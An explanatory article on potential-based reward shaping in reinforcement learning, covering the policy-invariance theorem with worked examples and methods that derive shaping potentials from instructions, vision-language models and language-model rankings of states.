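# Potential functions and heuristics from language models for reinforcement learning

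## Sparse rewards and potential-based shaping

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns a task by trial and error. The agent acts, its situation changes, and it sometimes receives a numerical reward. Over many attempts, it learns to favour behaviour that brought more reward. Researchers have used the method to train game-playing programs, robot arms and, more recently, chatbots. However, the agent needs a lot of experience to learn, especially when it earns no reward until the task is complete.

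One remedy for sparse rewards is to give the agent extra rewards along the way. A designer chooses a potential function, which scores how promising each situation is, and adds a reward that depends on how the score changes. Designers used to write these functions by hand or derive them from demonstrations and formal task descriptions. Since 2019 they have also derived them from language, at first from written instructions and later from large language models and vision-language models, which also take images as input.

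Potential-based shaping rests on a theorem that Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999. If the added reward for each step is the discounted potential of the next state minus the potential of the current state, the optimal policy stays the same, however inaccurate the potential function is. This is useful when the potentials come from a language model, which may well be wrong.

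### The task as a Markov decision process

Researchers usually describe the task as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, transition probabilities T, a reward function R and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. T gives the probability of each next state after the agent takes a given action in a given state. The process is "Markov" because these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. In a maze, the state is the agent's position, and for a robot arm, it is the joint angles and the positions of the objects on the table.

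A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and the choice may be random. Following it produces a sequence of states and actions, called a trajectory, with rewards r₀, r₁, r₂, …. The discounted return of the trajectory is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, so a reward counts for less the later it comes. With γ = 0.9, for example, a reward of 1 on the eleventh step adds about 0.35. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) defines a policy as optimal if it maximises the expected return, which is the return averaged over all chance outcomes. Many tasks run in episodes, which end at a terminal state, such as the exit of the maze.

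The reward that defines the task is the base reward. A sparse reward is a base reward that is zero almost everywhere and positive only when the task is done. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) uses a version that gives 1 for reaching a goal state and 0 for every other step. A dense reward gives feedback at most steps, and someone usually has to write it by hand. One example is the negative of the distance between a robot's gripper and a drawer handle, plus a bonus for a firm grip.

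Sparse rewards are easy to specify, because they only require checking whether the task is done, such as whether a drawer is open, but they are hard to learn from. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) points out that all unsuccessful trajectories have the same return, so the agent gets no guidance from the reward until it reaches the goal by chance. After its first success, it still has to work out which of its many actions led to the reward.

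*Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* (2017) calculates how long random exploration takes to find the reward in a chain of states. At each step, one action moves the agent to the next state and the other ends the episode, and only the last state gives a reward. If the chain takes twenty steps, an agent that chooses at random reaches the end about once in a million (2²⁰) episodes, and each additional step doubles the number of episodes needed.

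Standard exploration methods do not solve this problem. In the most common one, ε-greedy, the agent takes the action that currently looks best but, with a small probability ε, takes a random one instead. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) treats the same kind of chain as a "combination lock" and shows that the gap in reward between ε-greedy and the optimal policy grows exponentially with the length of the episode. ε-greedy does tolerably well in one-step problems. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022) attributes part of the problem to the agent making its random choices one at a time, with no consistent direction, so that it stays near where it started.

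According to *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2022), an agent with A actions available at each step needs on the order of A^H samples to find a goal H steps away. In the paper's example H is 13, and with four directions to move in, 4¹³ is about 67 million. In one variant of the example, small rewards are placed at regular intervals along the shortest path, so the agent only has to find its way from one to the next. In another, the rewards are misplaced and lead the agent away from the goal, and finding it still takes exponentially many episodes.

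### The bicycle that rode in circles

Reward shaping adds an extra reward F to the base reward R to speed up learning. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes the agent as training on R + F while its designers judge it by R alone. The risk is that the behaviour that earns the most R + F may not earn the most R.

The classic case is *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998), in which an agent had to learn to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, Randløv and Alstrøm gave the agent a bonus whenever it headed for the goal, with no matching penalty when it headed the other way. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, according to a passage from them quoted in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*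 (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides on the 1999 theorem. The learning algorithm had worked as it should. The agent earned the bonus on the half of each circle where it approached the goal and received no penalty on the other half, so it could keep collecting reward indefinitely.

Klassen gives a numerical example. Four cells lie in a row, each step gives a reward of −1, the step from the last cell into the goal gives 100, and there is no discounting. If the designer adds 3 to the reward for every step right, a step right gives 2, a step left still gives −1, and each back-and-forth gains the agent 1. Repeating this enough times gives more than any goal reward, so going straight to the goal is no longer optimal. Getting high reward in a way the designer did not intend is called specification gaming or, in many papers, reward hacking.

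Subtracting as much reward for a step left as the agent receives for a step right fixes this. Klassen assigns the four cells potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and sets the bonus for each move to the new cell's potential minus the old cell's. Stepping right and back left now gives a total reward of −2, the same as without the bonus.

### The theorem and its proof

Ng, Harada and Russell made this repair general. Give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential. When the agent moves from s to s′, add to the base reward

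F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

R + F and R then have the same optimal policies. Adding reward of this form is called potential-based shaping, and the property that it leaves the optimal policies unchanged is called policy invariance.

The theorem has a converse. Without prior knowledge of the transitions or the base reward, only terms of this form are guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy (apart from changes such as multiplying the whole reward by a positive number). Other bonuses can also be safe under further assumptions about the task or the bonuses themselves, though Bahrpeyma notes that people sometimes read the converse as ruling them out.

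The proof takes a few lines. Follow one episode through its states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, discount each shaping term by the time at which it arrives, and add:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The opening bracket contributes +γΦ(s₁). The next one, multiplied by its discount, contributes −γΦ(s₁), and the two cancel. The same happens to γ²Φ(s₂), to γ³Φ(s₃) and to everything else in the middle. The sum collapses like a folding telescope, hence the name "telescoping", and after N steps only the two ends remain:

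γᴺΦ(end) − Φ(start).

If the potential is zero where the episode ends, the discounted shaping rewards sum to −Φ(start). The same is true in a task that never ends, provided Φ is bounded, because the term containing γᴺ shrinks towards zero as N grows. The agent's choices do not affect where it starts, so shaping shifts the return of every policy from that state by the same constant and does not change which policy is best. This holds even when the environment is random, because the sum is −Φ(start) on every path the agent might take.

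Klassen derives the same result for single actions. Let Q\*(s, a) be the best expected return available after taking action a in state s. Shaping changes it to Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s). All actions in a state lose the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change. The same subtraction applies to any policy's values, so a policy that is nearly optimal on the shaped reward is nearly optimal in the original task, by the same margin. Training seldom finds the exact optimum, so this may be the more useful part of the result in practice.

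### Five cells in a row

An agent starts in cell 0 of a row of cells numbered 0 to 4 and can step left or right. Reaching cell 4 ends the episode and gives a reward of 1, every other step gives 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Cells 0 to 3 have scores of 0.1, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.7 for closeness to the goal, and cell 4 has a score of 0 by rule. The score of cell 2 is wrong, because cell 2 is nearer to the goal than cell 1 and should have a higher score.

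| Step | Shaping term | Discount | Discounted term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 → 1 | 0.9 × 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.26 | 1 | 0.2600 |
| 1 → 2 | 0.9 × 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.13 | 0.9 | −0.1170 |
| 2 → 3 | 0.9 × 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.33 | 0.81 | 0.2673 |
| 3 → 4 | 0.9 × 0 − 0.7 = −0.70 | 0.729 | −0.5103 |

The last column adds up to −0.1, which is −Φ of cell 0. Walking straight to the goal earns 0.9³ = 0.729 in base reward, and 0.629 with shaping.

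If the agent instead moves right, left, and then right all the way, it arrives two steps later, and the base return falls to 0.9⁵, about 0.590. The shaping terms are 0.26, −0.31, 0.26, −0.13, 0.33 and −0.70, and their discounted sum is again −0.1. The detour therefore lowers the return by about 0.139 with or without shaping. An agent that paces between cells 0 and 1 forever also collects a discounted total of −0.1 from shaping, and it gets no base reward. Single steps of a loop can have a positive shaping reward, as the step from 0 to 1 does. Bahrpeyma notes that potential-based shaping does not remove reward from loops, but no policy can raise its total by going round them.

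By contrast, a plain bonus of 0.5 for each step right, with no penalty for steps left, gives endless pacing between cells 0 and 1 a higher return (about 2.63) than walking to the goal (about 2.45). An agent that maximizes return would therefore keep pacing, much as the bicycle agent rode in circles.

The wrong score can still slow learning. An agent that steps from cell 1 to cell 2 for the first time receives −0.13 for a correct move, and may turn back a few times before it learns that the move was right. Perfect scores would prevent this. Klassen points out that if Φ equals the best return available from each state (0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1 in this row), every correct step gives a reward of exactly zero and every mistake gives less. The agent can then tell a good move from a bad one without looking ahead.

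### What the guarantee requires

The potential Φ must be a function of the state. A score for the agent's last ten moves qualifies only if the state includes those moves. Bahrpeyma treats such scores as ordinary shaping over an enlarged state, so the guarantee holds for the enlarged problem. Potentials that change during training need an extension of the theorem, which has its own conditions.

In tasks that never end, Φ also has to be bounded. With γ = 0.9, a score that grew by a ninth at every step would exactly offset the discounting, so the leftover term in the proof would never shrink to zero. A score on a fixed scale, such as 0 to 1 or 0 to 100, is bounded.

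The condition that is easiest to break is that Φ must be zero in every terminal state. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows that the sum of the shaping rewards over a finite episode includes the term γᴺΦ(end). Because the agent's actions affect where and when an episode ends, a nonzero potential there acts as an extra reward or penalty for ending in that state, and can make the wrong ending optimal. Grześ counts as terminal any state in which a trajectory stops, including an ordinary state the agent is in when a time limit expires. The same state can keep its usual potential in episodes that pass through it. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) did not address the potential of goal states, so programmers who use their formula as written can miss this rule.

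In the row of cells, the rule causes the −0.70 on the last step, which cancels the shaping rewards the agent collected on the way. With the base reward of 1, the agent still receives 0.30 for that step. If cell 3 had scored 3 instead of 0.7, the reward for the last step would be 1 − 3 = −2. Going to the goal would still be optimal, but an agent early in training would receive its largest penalty for reaching it. Müller and Kudenko (2026) therefore keep the potential below 0.9 when the goal reward is 1.

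None of this guarantees faster learning. Müller and Kudenko (2025) show that even true progress can earn a negative shaping reward if it is small. When Φ is positive, the gain from one state to the next must exceed (1 − γ)/γ times the current score for the shaping term to be positive. Cell 1 has a score of 0.4, so the next cell would need a score above 0.444. A score of 0.43 would correctly rank cell 2 above cell 1, but the agent would still receive a shaping reward of −0.013 for entering it. By this inequality, the required gain rises with the score and is largest near the goal, although the paper describes the problem as occurring at low scores.

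They also tested the perfect potential on a 25-by-25 grid, where the result depended on the agent's initial estimates of future reward. The agent learned quickly when all the estimates started at 0, but when they all started at −1, or all at 1, it had not settled on a good route after 100,000 training steps.

The theorem applies only to a reward added to the base reward. Many systems instead replace the base reward with a model's score, and the agent then optimises that score. Bahrpeyma separates the two cases because invariance is undefined once the original reward is gone, unless someone proves a separate link between the substitute and the task.

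### What a language model could supply

Someone still has to design Φ. One of the test problems in the 1999 work, as Klassen presents it, was a grid in which the agent had to pick up four numbered flags in order and then go to the goal. The hand-written potential was −((5 − n − 0.5)/5) × t, where n is the number of subgoals already reached and t is a rough estimate of the number of steps in the direct route to the goal. This formula contains only two pieces of knowledge about the task, the order of the subgoals and the approximate distance to the goal.

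Language models have a lot of knowledge of this kind. Text about kitchens and tools makes it plain that a hand has to reach a handle before it can pull a drawer open, and an agent that begins from nothing has to discover this by accident. The output can become a potential in several ways:

- A match to an instruction. A network judges how well the agent's behaviour fits a sentence that describes the task. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) credits Goyal, Niekum and Mooney (2019) with extending potential-based shaping to a potential of this sort, computed from how often the agent has used each action over a stretch of time.
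- A ranking. The model sees two states and answers which is closer to the goal, and a small network turns many such answers into one number per state. Müller and Kudenko (2026) do this with pairs of images.
- A plan. The model writes down the steps of the task in order, and Φ rises as the agent completes them, much as n does in the flag problem.
- Program code. The model writes a function that computes progress from quantities such as positions and distances.
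- A direct score. The model reads a description of the state, or looks at an image of it, and replies with a number.

A text-only language model needs someone to translate states into text, which Müller and Kudenko (2026) describe as considerable manual work for each new environment. Code needs named variables. Images avoid both problems, but calling a large vision-language model repeatedly during training is expensive, so Müller and Kudenko use a small one and accept less accurate answers.

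There is some evidence on which form is most reliable, but it comes from using model output as a reward, not as a potential. Klissarov and colleagues compared several forms in 2025, and Müller and Kudenko (2026) summarise the findings. Similarity between a state and a goal text matched the true objectives poorly. Code matched them better where the environment offered useful variables, and direct scores missed too much in complicated environments. Rewards learned from a model's preferences worked best, but they were noisy and sometimes encouraged unwanted behaviour. An error of that kind in a reward changes what the agent is trying to do, but in a potential that meets the conditions above it misleads the agent for a while without changing the best route, as the bad score of cell 2 did.

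## Scoring how well behaviour matches an instruction

An instruction such as "climb down the ladder" can be used to measure an agent's progress if a program can tell whether the agent is following it. Before large language models, researchers trained a small neural network to judge this from examples of behaviour that people had described in words. Much of the early work used Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player crosses rooms full of ladders, ropes and enemies and earns almost no points for doing so. Kaplan, Sauer and Sosa (2017), in *Beating Atari with Natural Language Guided Reinforcement Learning*, trained a standard agent on the game for more than 200 million frames, and it still scored 0.

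They then gave an agent a list of instructions to complete in order. A network compared the last two frames with the current instruction, and when the two matched, the agent received a small bonus and moved on to the next one. After 10 million frames, this agent scored 500 points. The best published agent in their comparison scored 76, but none of the published agents had instructions to follow.

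The bonus was not a difference of potentials, so it could have changed the optimal policy. An earlier trial on the game Breakout suggests that such a bonus may hurt performance in the long run. An agent given a hand-coded bonus for keeping the paddle under the ball learned much faster at first, but the agent without it had caught up after 36,000 training iterations and was ahead after 100,000.

### LEARN

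*Using Natural Language for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Goyal, Niekum and Mooney, 2019) defines a potential based on how well an agent's behaviour matches an instruction. Its network, LEARN (LanguagE-Action Reward Network), takes as input the instruction and a summary of the agent's actions, but not the screen.

For training data, they cut 2,708 three-second clips from 20 recordings of people playing the game and paid Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to describe them. The resulting 6,870 descriptions varied in quality. Cao, Ramachandra and Yu (2023) reused the dataset in *Temporal Video-Language Alignment Network for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* and quoted descriptions such as "go to upstaird" and "RUN STRIGHT TOWRADS LADDER".

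LEARN reduces each stretch of play to an action-frequency vector. The vector has one entry for each available action, which is the share of steps on which the player used it. If a player presses down on 6 of 10 steps, left on 2 and nothing on 2, the entries are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, with zeros elsewhere. The network sees many pairs of a vector and a description and learns to sort them into two classes, RELATED if the description fits the play and UNRELATED if it does not. Its output is a probability for each class, and the potential is

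Φ = p(related) − p(unrelated),

which lies between −1 and 1.

While the agent learns a new task, LEARN recomputes Φ at every step from all the actions taken so far in the episode and gives the agent a shaping reward based on the change. Suppose the instruction is to climb down a ladder, and another press of "down" raises p(related) from 0.70 to 0.75. Φ then rises from 0.4 to 0.5, and with γ = 0.99 the shaping reward is 0.99 × 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.095. If the agent starts pressing "left" instead, "down" makes up a smaller share of its actions, Φ falls, and the agent loses the reward it gained.

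Goyal, Niekum and Mooney tested this on 15 tasks in the game. In each, the agent had to get from a fixed start to a fixed goal, and the base reward was 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else. After 500,000 steps, agents with the language reward had averaged 1,529 successful episodes, compared with 903 for agents without it. The language reward made learning significantly faster on 11 tasks and significantly slower on one.

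The paper claims a speed-up of about 30%, which is a fair rounding of 28%. Agents with the language reward reached 903 successes after 358,464 steps, while agents without it took 500,000. The paper also claims 60% more successes, which is too low, because the increase from 903 to 1,529 is 69%.

Results also differ greatly between tasks, which the averages don't show. In Cao and colleagues' plots for the same benchmark, the agent succeeds roughly 12,000 times on task 4 with LEARN and 6,000 times without it, but about 90 times on task 6 with LEARN. If those figures match the original runs, task 4 accounts for nearly two thirds of the total gain. The count of 11 tasks out of 15 is therefore better evidence than the average.

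However, LEARN did not perform strongly in an outside test. Mirchandani, Karamcheti and Sadigh (2021), in *ELLA*, reimplemented it as a comparison for their own method in BabyAI, a grid world whose layout changes between episodes. They suggest that action frequencies are informative only when the layout is fixed. If the ladder is always in the same place, "go to the ladder" always needs roughly the same mix of actions. But if an object can be anywhere, the share of left turns reveals little about whether the agent is approaching it.

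The test also put LEARN at a disadvantage. Its network had trained on simple instructions such as "go to the red ball", but during reinforcement learning it had to score longer ones, such as those to put one object next to another. After trying several values, Mirchandani and colleagues multiplied the language reward by 0.01 in an environment where the reward for success was up to 20, so the agent was learning almost without shaping. The example command in *rl-learn*, the released code for LEARN, uses a weight of 1.

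### Potentials that depend on past actions

LEARN's potential depends on what the agent has done as well as where it is. If one agent reaches the foot of a ladder by jumping and another by walking, Φ can differ even though the game state is the same. The 1999 theorem therefore applies only if the state includes the action tallies, and Goyal, Niekum and Mooney prove in an appendix that the guarantee then holds.

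Write the enlarged state as (s, c), where s is the state of the game and c the number of times the agent has used each action. The next tally depends only on the current tally and the chosen action, so the enlarged problem is still a Markov decision process. The game itself ignores the tally, so the best return available after action a is still Q\*(s, a). Potential-based shaping changes it to

Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s, c).

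The tally c is already fixed when the agent chooses its next action, so the best action in s stays the best whatever the agent did before.

Okudo and Yamada (2021) show in *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* that the same derivation works for a potential over the whole history of visited states. In their method, a person names a few subgoals on the way to the goal. If the potential is high only in the subgoal states, the agent loses the gain as soon as it moves on. Making the potential proportional to the number of subgoals reached so far avoids this, but the potential then depends on the history. In their experiments on two navigation tasks and a robot picking task, the agent learned faster with the history-based potential.

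The guarantee on the enlarged state holds only if Φ is zero at the end of every episode, whatever the history. Φ may depend on past actions but not on the one the agent is about to choose, because the amount subtracted would then differ between actions. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* describes a 2003 extension that allows Φ to depend on the next action, but the learner has to add the potential back to its value estimates during training.

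In practice, an agent that sees only the current screen cannot tell why the same move earns a positive shaping reward in one episode and a negative one in the next. The ranking of policies does not change, but the shaping rewards look partly random to this agent, which can make its value estimates harder to learn.

Mirchandani and colleagues object to the zero-at-the-end rule. Their method, ELLA, adds a bonus λ the first time in an episode that the agent completes a simple instruction relevant to its task, such as going to the ball it has to move. If the episode succeeds, ELLA subtracts the bonuses at the final step, adjusted for discounting. Subtracting them in failed episodes would also preserve the optimal policies, but the researchers argue that it would hurt learning, because an agent that got halfway would end with the same total as one that did nothing. An agent that learns from individual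 steps would still receive the bonuses along the way, so the harm may be smaller than the totals suggest.

ELLA therefore leaves the bonuses in place after a failure and keeps them too small to compete with success. A sufficient condition is

λ < γᴴ r_H / n,

where H is the maximum episode length, r_H the reward for succeeding at the last possible moment and n the number of simple instructions. In their one-room task H is 128, n is 36 and r_H is 2, so with γ = 0.99 the bonus has to stay below about 0.015, while a quick success pays close to 20. A bonus that small may do little. Mirchandani and colleagues note that knowing how many steps the task really needs allows a larger one.

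### PixL2R: from actions to camera images

Action frequencies cannot capture instructions that refer to objects, such as "go towards the key", and they require a fixed list of actions, which a robot arm lacks because its movements vary continuously. *PixL2R* (Goyal, Niekum and Mooney, 2020) therefore replaces the action counts with images. It takes video frames of the robot from three camera angles, because an object hidden from one camera is often visible to another. One part of the network condenses the frames, another condenses the instruction, and the final layers combine them into a single relatedness score, which serves as the potential.

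The test domain was Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm presses buttons, turns taps and opens windows. Goyal and colleagues chose 13 tasks and built 100 scenarios for each, with the target object and usually some others at random positions on the table. They trained a separate agent on each of the 1,300 scenarios, using the benchmark's hand-written dense reward, and recorded one video of each agent doing the task. Mechanical Turk workers supplied 520 descriptions.

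To make an unrelated pair, Goyal and colleagues usually combined a video with the description of a task involving a different object in the same scene. Otherwise the network could have learned to check, for example, whether a button was on the table rather than whether the robot was pressing it.

The scorer also has to judge unfinished attempts, since the agent is always partway through one. After a few frames, a robot heading for the button looks much like one heading for the tap next to it, and training the network to sort such fragments into RELATED and UNRELATED made it worse at judging complete videos. Goyal and colleagues switched to a target that grows with the length of the fragment:

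target = s × l / L,

where l is the number of frames shown, L the length of the whole video, and s is 1 for a related pair and −1 for an unrelated one. If the full video has 130 frames, the first 13 have a target of 0.1 when the description fits and −0.1 when it does not, and the full video has 1 or −1. A wrong guess early on costs the network little. The score also becomes a measure of progress, because a robot that is following the instruction should see it climb steadily from 0 to 1.

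Φ should be close to 1 just before success, so a final potential of zero would almost cancel the base reward of 1 for reaching the goal. The paper cites Grześ's result on terminal states, but its shaping reward formula makes no exception for the last step, so the term γᴺΦ(end) remains in the sum. With a discount of 0.99, this term is less than 1% of Φ(end) when an episode runs to the 500-step limit. In this setting, it is therefore probably harmless for long failures and mostly adds to the reward for quick successes.

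Goyal and colleagues trained agents for 500,000 steps on 39 held-out scenarios, three for each task. They compared rewards only on the 16 scenarios where the dense reward had significantly outperformed the sparse one, reasoning that the other 23 were either easy enough to learn without help or too hard even with a dense reward. On these 16, adding the language reward to the sparse reward gave significantly more successes (p = 0.007). Adding it to the dense reward also helped (p = 0.034), which they attribute to badly tuned hand-written rewards. Because of this selection, the results apply to tasks where some dense reward was already known to work.

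They also removed parts of the system one at a time, always with the dense reward included:

| Reward | Mean successful episodes | p-value against dense reward alone |
|---|---|---|
| Dense reward alone | 79.4 | – |
| Dense + PixL2R | 126.9 | 0.034 |
| Last frame only | 133.5 | 0.011 |
| Word order ignored | 138.3 | 0.0004 |
| Frame order ignored | 78.4 | 0.96 |
| One camera | 100.4 | 0.38 |
| RELATED/UNRELATED classes | 102.0 | 0.64 |

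In this domain, scoring only the last frame worked at least as well as scoring the whole sequence. The last-frame potential depends only on the current image, so if the image shows everything relevant, the original theorem applies without an enlarged state. Ignoring word order also did no harm, since words such as "green" and "button" are enough to identify most of these tasks.

### A video version of LEARN and the need for labelled data

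Cao and colleagues applied the same idea to Montezuma's Revenge in 2023. They replaced LEARN's action frequencies with 15 frames from each clip and encoded the descriptions with the pretrained language model BERT. Their agents reached about 1,760 successful episodes after 500,000 steps, compared with about 1,500 for LEARN.

It is unclear how much of the gain comes from the better input. They used the published LEARN results as their baseline, and their network classified only 67% of pairs correctly, against about 82% for LEARN. They drew the mismatched descriptions from other moments of the same recording, which may have made classification harder. They say the matching probability goes into the agent's intermediate rewards but do not describe taking differences of potentials, so it is unclear whether policy invariance holds.

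BERT supplied some general knowledge of language, but the network still had to learn from labelled clips what a skull or a rope looks like in this game. Cao and colleagues say this takes thousands of pairs of instructions and behaviour, which makes the method harder to move to other environments. PixL2R can handle new tasks only if their objects and vocabulary closely match its training data, which contained 248 different words. All its test scenarios came from the 13 tasks it had trained on, so the results show that it copes with new object positions and new wordings, but not whether it copes with new tasks. Producing its videos also took a hand-written dense reward for every task, although human demonstrations could have been used instead.

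The need for labelled data is manageable when labels are easy to generate. Kaplan and colleagues labelled 18,000 frames of Montezuma's Revenge with code that recognised objects on the screen, and Mirchandani and colleagues used BabyAI's built-in expert to produce 15,000 example episodes of simple tasks. Mirchandani and colleagues' method, ELLA, learned as well with 2,000 examples as with all 15,000, but more slowly with 500. With 100, the network that detects completed instructions was right only 66% of the time, and the noise in its rewards ruined the agent's training.

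## Potentials learned from a model's rankings of states

LEARN and PixL2R needed labelled examples to learn which behaviour fits which instruction. A large vision-language model's training data already includes images of drawers, taps and kitchens, so a programmer can describe the goal in a sentence and train the score network on the model's rankings instead.

### Why researchers ask for comparisons

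*RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested two kinds of feedback on seven simulated tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, opening a drawer and folding a cloth. The model either compared images or, more simply, gave each image a score. Agents that learned from the comparisons did better on all seven tasks. The direct scores were useless on the drawer task, where the network trained on them predicted 0 for every state, probably because the model had given most images a 0.

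Older vision-language models such as CLIP convert an image and a sentence into two vectors rather than answering questions. The cosine of the angle between the vectors measures how well the image fits the sentence. *Preference VLM* (2025) plots this similarity over the course of an expert's attempt at a task. It should rise as the expert gets closer to finishing, but it only partly tracks progress, and the paper calls it too coarse for fine manipulation. When Wang and colleagues used this similarity as a reward, agents solved only the pole-balancing task.

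In RL-VLM-F, the program stores images of the agent's behaviour and draws random pairs from them. It first prompts the model to describe how well each image meets the goal. It then gives the model this description and prompts it to choose the first image, the second image or no difference. The program discards pairs that the model labels as no different. When Wang and colleagues asked for this choice in a single prompt, agents did worse on three of the four tasks tested. *Real-World Offline Reinforcement Learning from Vision Language Model Feedback* (2024) uses the same procedure to add rewards to a fixed set of recorded data.

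In RL-VLM-F, the network's score is the agent's only reward. Even so, on six of the seven tasks its agents matched agents trained on comparisons from the benchmark's own reward function. They did better at sweeping a cube into a hole. The benchmark's reward includes a bonus for grasping the cube, which the task does not require, and Wang and colleagues suspect that this explains the difference.

The model's answers were more often right than wrong on every task, and they were more accurate when the two images differed more in progress. This is a difficulty for shaping, which rewards the agent for moving between neighbouring states that look almost the same. The network has to learn these small differences from answers about larger ones.

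### Turning answers into scores

The usual method is the Bradley–Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for ranking items by paired comparisons. Each state s has a score σ(s), and the model assumes that a state wins a comparison in proportion to e raised to its score:

P(b beats a) = e^σ(b) / (e^σ(a) + e^σ(b)).

Dividing the top and bottom by e^σ(b) gives

P(b beats a) = 1 / (1 + e^−(σ(b) − σ(a))).

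The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. Equal scores give 0.5, and a lead of 1 for b gives 0.73.

Training adjusts the scores to make the collected answers as probable as possible. For each answer, the loss is −ln P, where P is the probability of that answer under the current scores. The loss is near zero when the scores strongly favor that answer and large when they strongly favor the opposite one.

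In the row of five cells from the opening section, cell 1 has a score of 0.4 and cell 2 wrongly has 0.3. Suppose a language model ranks cell 2 as closer to the goal. The scores give this ranking a probability of 1/(1 + e^0.1) = 0.475, so the loss is 0.744. To reduce the loss, training raises cell 2's score and lowers cell 1's, each in proportion to 1 − 0.475 = 0.525. If training adjusted the two scores directly with a step size of 0.5, cell 2 would rise to about 0.56 and cell 1 would fall to about 0.14. This would raise the ranking's probability to 0.605 and lower the loss to 0.503. In practice, training adjusts the network's weights, so the scores of similar states change too.

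Adding 5 to every score would leave all the probabilities unchanged, so comparisons alone don't determine a zero point or an upper limit for the scores. Anyone who wants to use the scores as a potential has to set both.

A model may also give different answers when it sees the same pair several times. Let c be the share of its answers that favour b, and p the probability that the scores give to b. The average loss for the pair is

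−c ln p − (1 − c) ln(1 − p),

which is smallest when p = c. For a pair on its own, this means

σ(b) − σ(a) = ln(c / (1 − c)).

If nine answers in ten favour b, the gap between the scores ends up at 2.20. With six in ten it is 0.41, and with five in ten it is zero. If the answers are unanimous, no finite gap is large enough, so the gap keeps growing until training stops or other pairs limit it.

### Score differences as the whole reward

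In *Navigating Noisy Feedback*, Lin, Shi and colleagues (2024) built their method on the case where the model, asked repeatedly to rank two states, prefers each about half the time. They prove that the scores of the two states converge as the answers approach an even split. If the agent's reward is the difference between the scores of successive states, the agent then gets almost no reward for moving between them.

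Lin and colleagues tested this in three small grid worlds. In NoLock the agent walks to a target, in Lock it has to fetch a key and open a door first, and MultiLock has two locked doors. They had four language models compare consecutive states described in text, with a worked example in the prompt, and checked 1,000 pairs per task against the correct ranking. Each entry below gives the share of correct answers, followed in brackets by the accuracy of the network trained on those answers.

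| Task | Llama-3 8B | Mixtral | Llama-3 70B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NoLock | 0.69 (0.77) | 0.76 (0.89) | 0.93 (0.98) | 1.0 (1.0) |
| Lock | 0.54 (0.55) | 0.65 (0.74) | 0.89 (0.97) | 0.98 (0.98) |
| MultiLock | 0.58 (0.66) | 0.60 (0.66) | 0.90 (0.96) | 0.99 (0.99) |

The network was usually more accurate than the answers it learned from. It gives each state a single score and is fit to many answers about similar states, so isolated mistakes partly cancel out. On Lock, this barely helped with Llama-3 8B, whose answers were close to random guesses.

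Lin and colleagues trained five agents for each combination of task and reward, using one answer per pair of states. When the answers came from GPT-4 or Llama-3 70B, agents that received score differences learned fastest in the grid worlds and ended with the highest return. They beat agents that received the score itself at each step, which the paper calls "direct reward". With Mixtral and Llama-3 8B, none of the methods solved Lock or MultiLock.

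The gains were small on three simulated control tasks, and with the weaker models direct reward did better on Hopper, a one-legged robot that has to move forward without falling. Lin and colleagues attribute this to their prompt, which asked the models to compare the robot's speed in two states and so led the weaker ones to favour going faster over simply moving forward.

Asking the same question several times helped the weaker models. Lin and colleagues first simulated this on MultiLock by making several copies of correct rankings and flipping some at random. When answers were right 60% of the time, agents had a return of about 0 with one query per pair and came close to the optimum with ten. They then asked Mixtral each question five times on NoLock, Lock and two of the control tasks. On all four, agents trained on score differences learned faster and reached higher returns than with one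 query. The gain was largest on Lock, where five queries for each of 2,200 pairs came to 11,000 in total.

### What goes missing without γ and the base reward

The reward in this method is σ(next state) − σ(current state). Lin and colleagues call it potential-based, but it lacks the factor γ and replaces the base reward instead of adding to it. The 1999 guarantee for potential-based shaping therefore does not apply.

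In the five-cell example, leaving γ out of the formula rewards the agent for stepping back and forth. An agent that steps from cell 2, with a score of 0.3, to cell 3, with a score of 0.7, and back earns 0.4 and then −0.4. Discounting by 0.9 shrinks the loss to 0.36, so the agent gains 0.04 from the round trip. With γ in the formula, the two rewards are 0.33 and −0.43, and the agent loses 0.057 after discounting.

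An agent that paces between these cells forever collects about 0.21 in total. If the goal, cell 4, has a score of 1, walking straight there earns 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.67, which is better. If cell 4 has a score of 0, as the rule for terminal states requires, the walk earns 0.4 − 0.9 × 0.7 = −0.23, so pacing is best. The rule preserves the optimal policy when the goal gives a base reward, but without one the agent receives only a penalty for entering the goal.

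In a task that never ends, the discounted sum of the score differences is

−σ(s₀) + (1 − γ)[σ(s₁) + γσ(s₂) + γ²σ(s₃) + …].

The bracket is the return the agent would get if its reward were the score itself, and the remaining terms do not depend on its actions. Rewarding score differences therefore gives the same optimal policies as rewarding the score directly in such a task, and any advantage of the differences comes from easier learning.

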